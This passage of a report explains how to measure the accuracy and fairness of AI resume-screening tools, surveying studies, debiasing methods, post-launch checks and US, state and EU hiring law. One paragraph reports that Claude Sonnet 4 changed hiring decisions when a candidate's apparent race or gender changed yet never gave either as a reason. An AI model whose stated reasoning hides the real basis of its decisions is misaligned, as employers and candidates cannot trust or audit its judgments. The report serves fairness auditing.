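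The half-point figure is the closest to an AUC, but an AUC compares only suitable candidates with unsuitable ones. In many of these pairs, one resume meets every requirement and the other also has a preferred qualification. Both candidates are suitable, so an AUC would not compare them.

The models also read the two resumes side by side, so they could choose A over B, B over C and C over A. This is impossible when each resume has its own score, so a model that scores resumes one at a time may rank them differently than its choices in pairs would suggest.

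Finally, the score depends on how different the candidates are, which the tester decides. With half points, GPT-4o mini gets about 0.76, 0.90 and 0.95 on pairs that differ by one, two and three qualifications. Its overall score is 0.82 if those pairs make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the test, but 0.92 if they make up 10%, 30% and 60%. For the same reason, Claude Sonnet 4's score of 0.95 and Match Score's 0.85 don't show that Claude Sonnet 4 judges candidates better.

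The tests were also easier than real screening. When the researchers built pairs from real software engineers' resumes posted on Reddit, the share of correct choices fell by an average of nine percentage points. It was six points lower for nurse practitioner jobs than for software jobs.

### Equally qualified candidates from different groups

To test fairness, Castleman and colleagues reworded a resume without changing its qualifications and added details to each copy suggesting that the candidate was a Black or White man or woman. These details were either names, or awards and memberships that stated the group directly. When the models had to choose, several of them picked White men least often. The gap was smaller or reversed for a sales job that required German. GPT-5 chose the four groups at nearly equal rates, while Claude Sonnet 4, the most accurate model, chose them at clearly different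 rates. As with Eightfold's nine language models, ranking the models by accuracy gave a different order from ranking them by fairness.

When one candidate was better qualified, however, the models made errors at similar rates for all groups. The group signals thus seem to have mattered mainly as tie-breakers, rather than as a penalty large enough to put weaker candidates ahead. Tie-breakers can still affect many people if an employer has far more well-qualified applicants than places.

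Tests that force a choice can also create gaps in selection rates. *Beyond the Name* (2026) analyzed 41,717 paired comparisons and found that format and position effects alone had produced a selection-rate ratio of 0.39, which would be extreme discrimination under the four-fifths rule but wasn't genuine bias. Castleman and colleagues randomized the order of the resumes, which should cancel position effects on average, but not a preference for a particular format.

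Accuracy and fairness can move in opposite directions when a model is allowed to choose neither candidate. With the original prompt, Google's Gemma 3 12B picked the better software engineer in 96% of unequal pairs but correctly chose neither in only 37% of equal ones. After a person reworded the prompt, the figures were 69% and 89%. With both prompts, nearly all of its errors on unequal pairs were refusals to choose. The new wording mostly made Gemma choose neither candidate more often, which improved its results on equal pairs but worsened them on unequal ones. The average across all nine models changed much less, so it would not have revealed this effect on its own.

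### A model that was equally accurate for women and men

Parasurama and Ipeirotis used a much larger set of real decisions, covering nearly 800,000 applicants for 3,608 jobs. They trained BigBird, a model designed for long texts, to predict from a resume and job details whether recruiters would advance the applicant. On 73,757 applications not used in training, its AUC was 0.83 for both women and men. With a sample this large, each figure has a margin of error of only about ±0.01, so a sizable difference between the two groups' AUCs is unlikely.

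The error rates were also similar for women and men, which makes a uniform penalty on women's scores less likely. But the labels were recruiters' decisions, so the model would have learned any bias the recruiters had.

The model already treated the two groups similarly by these measures, so fairness rules had little to correct. Requiring equal error rates barely changed how many women the simulated employers hired. Requiring equal selection rates slightly reduced the number, because recruiters had advanced women more often than men and the rule removed that difference. An employer that adopts a fairness rule without first measuring the gap may hire fewer people from the group it wanted to help.

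A second model predicted whether hiring managers would approve the shortlisted candidates. Its AUC was only 0.68, again for both sexes. The managers had information from interviews that wasn't in the resumes, and the shortlist had already excluded many weak applicants.

Parasurama and Ipeirotis argue that a tool that better predicts managers' decisions is often a worse screening tool. When the tool's ratings closely match the manager's, the manager's interview adds little new information. The two together find better people when they are equally accurate but pick up on different qualities. Similar ratings also weaken the effect of a gender-balanced shortlist, as in the simulations described earlier. A higher AUC against managers' decisions can therefore accompany less diversity and lower quality among those hired. The researchers had no job performance records, so they tested the effect on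 quality with simulated values.

### Group effects compared with qualifications and random variation

In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues at Malt, a European marketplace for freelancers, compared the effects of names with those of qualifications. They created 10,800 profiles of software developers by combining every value of skills, experience, reputation, pay and other details with names that suggested a European man, a European woman or an Arab man. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored each profile against 16 projects on a 10-point scale.

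Too little experience lowered the score by up to 2.25 points, a poor reputation by up to 1.19 and the wrong technical skills by up to 0.69. On average, a woman's name changed it by 0.002 points and an Arab man's by 0.001, less than half a percent of the effect of the wrong skills. But Hoffmann and colleagues found that the model weighted some qualifications differently depending on the candidate's apparent gender or ethnicity. They had no suitability labels, so they could measure how much each factor influenced the scores but couldn't determine whether that influence was justified.

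In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) tested two recent OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, and two "decision models", JEV and Laya, which return probabilities for fixed answers instead of writing text. To test for bias, they compared the effect of demographic information with random variation in the scores. They first scored 572 resumes for 11 jobs seven times without changing anything, then changed one resume at a time by adding a line that suggested or stated a gender, ethnicity or region of origin. They measured accuracy on a different set of 1,759 labeled pairs.

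| Model | AUC | Top-five places that changed on a rerun | Top-five candidates who dropped out after the added line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.647 | 29.6% | 24.5–50.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.636 | 18.3% | 3.7–14.8% |
| JEV | 0.632 | 2.9% | 0–8.2% |
| Laya | 0.520 | 0% | 11.8–23.5% |

Nearly a third of GPT-6 Luna's shortlist changed when the model was rerun with nothing altered, so a change in half of a shortlist after someone adds a line about ethnicity isn't necessarily a sign of severe discrimination. The two kinds of change aren't quite comparable, because a rerun gave every candidate a new score, while the added line affected only one candidate. Differences in average scores between groups are better evidence, and neither OpenAI model had a statistically significant one. JEV did have some, of up to 0.37 points out of 100, which the test could detect because JEV's scores were so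 stable. An unstable model can therefore seem fairer than a stable one because its noise hides small effects.

Laya's bias results mean little without its AUC. It gave the same resume the same score every time, and the largest gap between groups was only 0.24 points. But its AUC wasn't significantly above 0.5, and almost any added line, including one that indicated a White or male candidate, moved a resume down by a place or two. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in models that rank resumes by how closely the text matches a job. Some models were about as sensitive to changes unrelated to any group as to changes of race or gender, and the researchers suggest that apparent unfairness may partly be general brittleness.

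The AUCs of the other three models are surprisingly low for 2026, and Ul Haq and colleagues found no significant difference between them. Labeling errors may partly explain the low scores. The labels combined "good fit" and "potential fit" into one category, and borderline cases could easily have been labeled either way. If the errors were random and about a third of the labels were wrong, a model with a true AUC of 0.90 would score 0.64. Correcting for that many errors would raise Laya's AUC only to about 0.56, so poor labels can't account for its weak result.

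### Removing names and other signals

The simplest way to reduce bias is to delete names and other identifying details before scoring. This should barely reduce accuracy, since names carry almost no information about qualifications, but it may not reduce bias much either. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (2026) audited a resume sorter that removes identifying details. When the auditors put different names back on 300 resumes, the scores moved by about 0.6 points out of 100 on average, close to the effect of changing a phone number. At most one resume entered or left the top group. Hiding the names of employers and other institutions had about twice the effect of changing candidates' names.

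Redaction software also misses some personal details. The sorter removed every email address but only 87.9% of phone numbers. It removed 96.6% of surnames after a repair, before which it did not recognize names with a middle initial. A tester should therefore search the redacted text for the original details before relying on it.

Even complete redaction leaves other clues to gender, such as the hobbies and languages that *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* warns about. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) measured how much of this information remained in 1,112 applications to a master's program in public policy. They converted the texts into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's content, and trained a model to predict each applicant's gender from them. Its AUC was 0.996 with the original texts and 0.813 after the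 researchers neutralized names, pronouns, titles and other obvious signals.

### Choosing what the model may use

This remaining information matters if an employer trains a model on biased decisions. Isley and colleagues treated the admissions officers' scores, which ranged from 4 to 20, as true. They created biased labels by raising men's scores and lowering women's, by up to 2.5 points on average, and trained models on those labels. With ordinary embeddings and the strongest bias, the model's top 20% of applicants included almost no women. The average true score of the people selected also fell, because less qualified men had replaced better-qualified women.

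The most effective method restricted what the model could learn from. The researchers worked with the admissions staff to list 396 criteria, such as courses, grades and work experience. Language models rated each application on these criteria, and the final model was given only the ratings. Gender was hard to predict from the ratings, with an AUC of 0.617. At every level of bias, this model selected the group with the best gender balance and the highest true scores.

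The model based on criteria predicted the true scores more accurately than models with access to the full embeddings, but it predicted the biased labels less accurately. An employer would normally test against the biased labels and, with only those labels, would have chosen the wrong model, as in the earlier example of women with career breaks.

Two other methods reduced a measure of bias but selected people with lower true scores. One averages the predictions for a male and a female version of every application, so a name-swap test always gives zero. It selected considerably fewer women than selection by the criteria did. Before any bias was added to the labels, the model had slightly favored applications that presented the applicant as a woman, apparently because gender was correlated with relevant strengths that the embeddings had missed. Averaging removed this advantage without adding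 the missing information. The other method removes everything correlated with gender from the embeddings, which pushes the model towards equal selection rates even when one group is better qualified.

These results come from one graduate program and from bias that the researchers added. A list of criteria also can't prevent every kind of bias. When Isley and colleagues made the labels favor economics, business and engineering majors, most of whom were men, the quality of the selected group fell as the bias grew. The model's inputs included each applicant's major, and it learned to overvalue those subjects.

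### Telling the model not to be biased

An employer using a ready-made language model can instruct it to ignore race and gender. Anzenberg and colleagues included such an instruction in their prompt, but the large gaps in racial impact ratios still appeared. The instruction couldn't have removed any gaps that came from differences in qualifications.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested four such instructions. With a short, simple prompt, the models invited candidates to interviews at nearly equal rates whatever their apparent race or gender. When the researchers kept the same instructions but added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture, the gap for Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 percentage points in favor of Black candidates. Across all models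 the gaps reached 12 points, always in favor of Black over White candidates and women over men.

Karvonen and Marks found that adding a description of Meta's culture to the prompt produced racial gaps of 6 to 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash when the models answered only yes or no. Asking for reasoning first removed the gaps, but they returned when the prompt included an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision on 63 resumes when the apparent race or gender changed, but it never gave either as a reason. Because the gaps are hard to predict and the reasoning may not reveal them, an employer has to run the bias test with the full prompt it will use. Karvonen and Marks didn't test whether the instructions changed how well the models ranked candidates.

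### Editing the model's internal activations

Karvonen and Marks had more success with changing the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads a text. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the model on texts that differ in the race or gender they suggest, and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one group's average from the other's and rescale the result. This gives a direction along which the activations of the two groups differ.
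3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along that direction.
4. When the model reads a resume, move its activations to the midpoint and leave everything else unchanged.

For one direction, the formula is:

*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*) *u*

Here *v* is the original activation, *u* is the direction scaled to length 1, *v* · *u* is the activation's position along that direction, and *b* is the midpoint. If texts about men average 3 along the direction and texts about women average 1, the midpoint is 2. Resumes at 2.6 and 1.1 both move to 2, so the model can no longer use this direction to tell them apart.

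The researchers found the directions using a separate set of invented decision scenarios, then applied them to real resumes. In four open models, the gaps usually fell below 1 percentage point and always stayed below 2.5. The method also worked when the only clue to race was membership in a college's alumni network, which removing names would not have hidden. It requires access to the model's internals, so an employer can't use it with a model that is available only through a commercial service.

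The loss of general ability varied by model. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, fell by 0.1 percentage points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma 2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. In settings without bias, the share of candidates that the models accepted changed by at most 1.8%.

Neither figure measures how well the models screen resumes. A model can keep its knowledge of history and chemistry but get worse at judging careers, and it can accept the same share of candidates but choose different people. Karvonen and Marks had no labels showing which candidates were suitable, so the effect on the AUC is unknown. An employer who wants to use the method should score the same labeled pairs before and after the edit, because this can detect a smaller change in the AUC than using two separate samples.

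## Checking a screening tool that is in use

The AUC and impact ratio that a tester measures before launch describe one model with one prompt, one cut-off and one set of candidates. Once an employer uses the tool, any of these can change, and recruiters may not follow its scores.

### What changes after launch

According to Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (May 2026), companies now get nearly three times as many applications for entry-level positions as in 2022. An employer with the same number of interview slots must therefore select a share of applicants about a third as large as before. In the earlier example, where two groups' average scores differ by 0.2 standard deviations, lowering the selection rate for the higher-scoring group from 10% to 3.3% reduces the impact ratio from 0.69 to 0.63, even though the model and its AUC haven't changed.

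A new model version can have a similar effect. Roy and colleagues found that the same score means different things in different language models. Suppose a cut-off of 70 selects 50% of the higher-scoring group and 42% of the other, which gives an impact ratio of 0.84. If an update lowers everyone's score by 0.6 standard deviations, the AUC stays the same, but the cut-off now selects 27% of the higher-scoring group and 21% of the other, and the impact ratio falls to 0.77. Roy and colleagues advise employers to calibrate a screening tool on their own jobs, for example in a small pilot study. An employer would have to repeat this after every update.

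Vendors may not announce their updates. A tester can watch for them by keeping a fixed set of, say, 100 old resumes and rescoring it every month. If about 5 of the 100 usually cross the cut-off on a rerun and this month 15 did, then the model, the prompt or the file conversion has almost certainly changed. This check needs no labels, but the tester has to rescore labeled pairs to find out whether the tool got better or worse. The employer's new hiring records can't replace those pairs, because the records contain outcomes only for people the tool let through.

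### Identical CVs with different scores

The campaign group Privacy International tested two commercial recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, for *Humanless Resources?* (July 2026). It created ten identical listings for a technologist and ten test candidates with the same CV. Each candidate applied to one listing, as a real applicant would, and then all ten applied to the first listing. The group did the same for a legal officer.

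Both platforms gave identical CVs different scores. On Talenteria, the differences were large enough to decide between an interview and a rejection. With only ten candidates per job, the test shows that this can happen, but not how often it would happen to real applicants. Talenteria's website mentions ChatGPT for initial screening, though the group couldn't establish whether the platform also used a model of its own. Manatal described its AI features as a beta version.

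The group also had ChatGPT write CVs from the wording of the job descriptions. These scored higher than the human-written CVs, even though they didn't name the candidate's employers or university. The group tested too few CVs to show how large this advantage is in general, but it could matter a great deal as more applicants use tools like ChatGPT. Suppose a screening tool has an AUC of 0.76, and half of the suitable and half of the unsuitable candidates switch to AI-written CVs that raise their scores by one standard deviation. The AUC falls only to 0.74, but half the time, an unsuitable candidate with an AI-written CV now outscores a suitable candidate without one.

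### Four million applications, position by position

The largest study of a screening tool in use concerns online games, not resumes or language models. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, analyzed 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The same vendor, pymetrics, assessed all the applicants using 12 or 16 games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model recommended everyone who scored above 0.5, which was 58.2% of applicants for the average position. Employers were likely to reject the rest without a person considering them.

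The tool passed the four-fifths rule when all the applications were pooled. It recommended 58.3% of White, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants, so the lowest impact ratio among these four groups was 0.90.

Bommasani and colleagues then looked at each of the 1,746 positions separately. They counted adverse impact only if the impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant, which they tested with

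*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the selection rates of the group selected at the highest rate and the group compared with it, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are their numbers of applicants, and *p* is the selection rate of the two groups combined. A gap counts as significant if *z* is at least 1.96. In the first section's example, where 24 of 60 men and 12 of 40 women reached the cut-off, the women's impact ratio is 0.75, but *z* is 1.02, so the gap is not significant. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, *z* would be 3.2 and the gap would be significant.

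The researchers left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race, and they corrected for the large number of tests:

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact against the group | 10.62% | 5.32% |
| Applicants who applied to at least one of them | 30.70% | 18.53% |
| Applications that went to them | 25.87% (39,986) | 14.74% (115,317) |
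| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the most selected group | 11,513 | 29,320 |

Chance can't explain most of this, because the correction keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to about 5%. The same test found adverse impact against White applicants in only 0.5% of positions. (Stanford HAI's summary gives the 26% and 15% as shares of applicants, but they are shares of applications.)

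Pooling hid these gaps because differences in opposite directions canceled out. Suppose 100 Black and 100 White people apply for a warehouse job, and another 100 of each apply for a finance job. The tool recommends 90 Black and 70 White applicants for the warehouse job, and 30 Black and 50 White applicants for the finance job. Overall, it recommends 120 of 200 applicants in each group, so the impact ratio is 1.00, but the ratio for the finance job alone is 0.60.

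About 60% of applicants had no race on record, so many affected people went uncounted and many positions fell below the minimum of 30. Bommasani and colleagues therefore expect their figures to understate the problem.

They had no measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models identified good ones, so they couldn't tell how much of the gaps came from errors in the models. Even a high AUC on the vendor's own training labels would have shown only that the models could recognize people who played like current staff.

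The percentages don't apply to language models that read resumes, because the two kinds of tool use different information. Each position still needs to be analyzed separately, since gaps can cancel out in any pooled data. Tests before launch may also miss adverse impact in language models. The vendor tried to remove bias from every model it produced, and adverse impact still appeared among real applicants.

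### The same people rejected everywhere

An applicant whom one employer wrongly rejects can usually try another, but this helps less if both employers use the same vendor. Among people who applied to four positions in the pymetrics data, 10% got no recommendation, and among those who applied to ten, 4% got none. If every position had independently turned down the average 41.8% of applicants, the figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. Bommasani and colleagues compared more carefully, using each position's own rejection rate, and also found more applicants rejected by every position than independent decisions would produce.

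They found no such excess in an earlier experiment, in which researchers sent about 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large US companies that didn't share a single vendor. By contrast, the pymetrics models reused an applicant's stored game results for 330 days, and 42 of the models served more than one employer.

By the vendor's own standards, the rejected people had some chance of being recommended. The researchers had 495 models score 939 randomly chosen applicants, and each applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But people apply to a limited range of jobs. In a simulation where applicants applied more widely within that range, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

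Language models could produce the same pattern, because different vendors may build on the same underlying model. Employers can't detect this from AUC, because two tools can each have an AUC of 0.80 whether they reject the same suitable people or different ones. Random variation in scores would give some of the suitable people rejected by both tools another chance, but only by making individual decisions more arbitrary.

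### What human reviewers do with the scores

Wilson, Sim and colleagues concluded in *No Thoughts Just AI* (cited in *Resume-ing Control*, 2026) that biased recommendations from language models change people's hiring decisions and limit their autonomy. If so, an employer can't rely on recruiters as an independent check on a biased tool when they read its recommendations first.

Bommasani and colleagues cite some studies of real employers in which following an algorithm's recommendations led to better or less conventional hires, but also one in which people with algorithmic recommendations discriminated more than people without them. How far recruiters can depart from an algorithm's ranking also depends on the number of applications. The average pymetrics position had 2,404, too many for anyone to read. In one study with fewer applications, recruiters shortlisted between 18% and 31% of people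 from the bottom half of the ranking.

Suppose a tool recommends 50% of group A and 35% of group B, so its impact ratio is 0.70. Recruiters read every application and accept 80% of the recommended candidates and 25% of the others, regardless of group. They select 52.5% of group A and 44.3% of group B, which raises the impact ratio to 0.84. If they read only the recommended candidates, it stays at 0.70. Biased recruiters could lower it further. A tester should therefore calculate selection rates from both the tool's recommendations and the recruiters' decisions. Accuracy should also be measured at both stages, because a tool with a high AUC adds little if recruiters overrule its best recommendations.

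### How US law connects accuracy and impact ratios

In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test. Neither was significantly related to job performance, and both excluded more Black than White people. The company was liable even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. This principle, called disparate impact, is now part of Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, describes three steps in such a case. The last column adds the measurements that seem most useful at each step:

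| Step | Who has to prove it | Useful measurement |
|---|---|---|
| A particular practice causes a disparate impact | The person suing | Impact ratio for the position, with a test of significance |
| The practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity | The employer | AUC against a label that reflects the job |
| The employer refuses an equally effective alternative with less impact | The person suing | AUC and impact ratio of both tools on the same candidates |

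Evidence of accuracy therefore matters most where the impact ratio is low. An employer may never have to defend a tool with a ratio of 0.95, but if the ratio is 0.60, it may have to show that the scores relate to the job, which it can't do with a name-swap test.

Only some AUCs would help an employer show that a screening tool is valid. The EEOC's 1978 Uniform Guidelines accept three kinds of evidence that a selection method is valid. Criterion-related evidence shows that scores predict important parts of job performance. Content evidence shows that the method covers a representative part of the job, and construct evidence shows that it measures traits that matter for the job. An AUC computed against later job performance would be criterion-related evidence, but an employer would struggle to use one computed against recruiters' past decisions in this way.

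The third step resembles Anzenberg and colleagues' comparison of ten models on the same candidates. If another tool has both a higher AUC and a higher impact ratio than the current one, the employer needs a good reason, such as cost, not to switch.

### Federal enforcement in December 2026

The federal government no longer accepts this reading of the law. In its opinion of June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel called the Uniform Guidelines unconstitutional because they make employers liable without regard to likely intent and push them towards decisions based on race. The Justice Department says the opinion helps carry out Executive Order 14281, President Trump's 2025 order rejecting disparate-impact liability.

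Under the office's reading, selection procedures are presumed to be job-related. An employer has to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and only irrational or arbitrary practices can create liability. Few employers would then need an AUC to defend themselves, though a tool that performs no better than chance might count as arbitrary. The office would also defer to the employer's judgment where the effectiveness of an alternative is "reasonably debatable". Plaintiffs would then need precise AUC estimates, because the comparison is still debatable if the two tools' AUCs have wide, overlapping intervals.

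According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, former leaders of the agency object that the Supreme Court has long treated Title VII's disparate-impact rules as enforceable. They also criticize the office for relying on a concurrence by Justice Antonin Scalia that no other justice joined.

The opinion doesn't change the statute. *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring disparate-impact claims. The EEOC planned to rescind the Uniform Guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, but no final rule seems to have appeared by early December. Rescission would remove the official method for proving that a test is job-related. Employers would still have to prove it in court, and judges might continue to use the guidelines' principles. The federal personnel office, OPM, has already removed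 the guidelines from its own hiring rules but still requires federal hiring practices to be job-related.

Employers may also stop keeping some of the data needed for bias tests. The EEOC plans to propose ending their duty to keep records that allow them to analyze selection by race, sex and ethnicity. Impact ratios can't be calculated without those records. *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026) reports that the commission voted 2–1 in July to propose ending a separate yearly report on employees' race and sex. That report doesn't cover applicants, so it can't show how a tool treated them. The National Law Review suggests that employers keep their records anyway, since they may need them in court.

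### State, city and European rules

Some states are moving in the other direction. Paul, Weiss' *New York State and City Employment Law Update* (2026) describes an amendment that adds disparate impact to New York State's human rights law. Cunningham and Witt (2026) report that Illinois amendments in force since January 1, 2026 prohibit the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and require employers to give notice that they use it.

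New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have automated hiring tools audited for bias and to notify candidates about them. CIO Dive reported that the city would start enforcing the law on July 5, 2023. The audit must include impact ratios but need not include evidence of accuracy, so a tool that scored applicants at random could pass. For tools that produce scores, the city's rules base the ratio on the share of each group scoring above the median, and this ratio can look much better than the one at a strict cut-off. Bommasani and colleagues add that the city's sample calculation seems to merge data from different positions and employers. Such pooling hid the adverse impact in the pymetrics data.

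Enforcement has also been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes a December 2025 state audit that found enforcement "ineffective", partly because the city's compliance reviews were inaccurate. Employers also have considerable freedom to decide whether the law covers their tool. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

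The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring both measurements. It classifies systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk by default. Providers must state how accurate these systems are and how they measured it, check their data for possible bias, and make human oversight possible. Employers must monitor the systems in use. Bommasani and colleagues give August 2, 2026 as the starting date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, which for hiring systems would last until December 2027 at the latest, so employers may want to check the date in the current text of the Act.

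### A one-page reporting form

A report on a tool in use should let readers see what the tester measured and how precisely. Earlier sections gave ways to calculate intervals for an AUC and a name effect. For an impact ratio *r*, an approximate 95% interval runs from *r* / *k* to *r* × *k*, where

*k* = exp(1.96 × √[(1 − *s*₁)/*x*₁ + (1 − *s*₂)/*x*₂])

*s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two groups' selection rates, and *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the numbers of people selected. If an employer selects 30 of 250 women and 120 of 600 men, the ratio is 0.60 and *k* is 1.45, so the interval runs from 0.41 to 0.87.

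The form below shows a report for two positions. The tool, the employer and all the figures are invented. A real form would repeat the group comparisons for race and for combinations of race and gender.

| Item (invented example) | Claims handler | Data analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | ExampleRank 3.2, October 2026 | Same |
| Label source | Two trained reviewers who didn't see the scores; random sample of all applicants | Same |
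| Labeled pairs | 90 suitable, 210 unsuitable | 40 suitable, 160 unsuitable |
| AUC for the job | 0.78 (0.72–0.84) | 0.71 (0.61–0.81) |
| Cut-off | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Women selected by the tool | 150 of 500 (30%) | 30 of 250 (12%) |
| Men selected by the tool | 160 of 500 (32%) | 120 of 600 (20%) |
| Women's impact ratio, tool | 0.94 (0.78–1.13) | 0.60 (0.41–0.87) |
| Women's impact ratio after recruiters' review | 0.95 (0.69–1.32) | 0.55 (0.30–1.02) |
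| Name-swap test, women's minus men's scores | −0.1 points (−0.5 to 0.3) | −0.2 points (−0.7 to 0.3) |
| Score drop for a missing requirement | 6 points | 6 points |
| Cross-group AUC, suitable women against unsuitable men | 0.77 (0.68–0.86) | 0.62 (0.44–0.80) |
| Cross-group AUC, suitable men against unsuitable women | 0.79 (0.70–0.88) | 0.79 (0.68–0.90) |
| Pass or fail result changed on a rerun | 3% of applicants | 5% of applicants |
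| Date of test | December 1, 2026 | Same |
| Retest | By June 1, 2027, or after any change to the model, prompt or cut-off | Same |

For the data analyst position, the women's impact ratio is well below four-fifths, and *z* is 2.8. Pooling both positions would hide this problem, because the combined ratio is 0.94. Women's names hardly lower the score, so the cause is probably something else in the resumes or a real difference between the applicants. In the labeled sample, 12 of 70 women and 28 of 130 men were suitable, so even a perfect tool would have a ratio of about 0.80, which explains only part of the gap. The cross-group AUCs suggest that suitable women score too low, but the sample has only 12 suitable women, so the difference between the AUCs could be due to chance.

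This employer could keep the tool for claims handlers. For data analysts, it should have recruiters read every application without seeing the scores. Meanwhile, the tester should label more women's resumes and look for details that lower their scores. The employer should also start recording how well the analysts it hires do the job, because its current labels record only what reviewers thought of their resumes.
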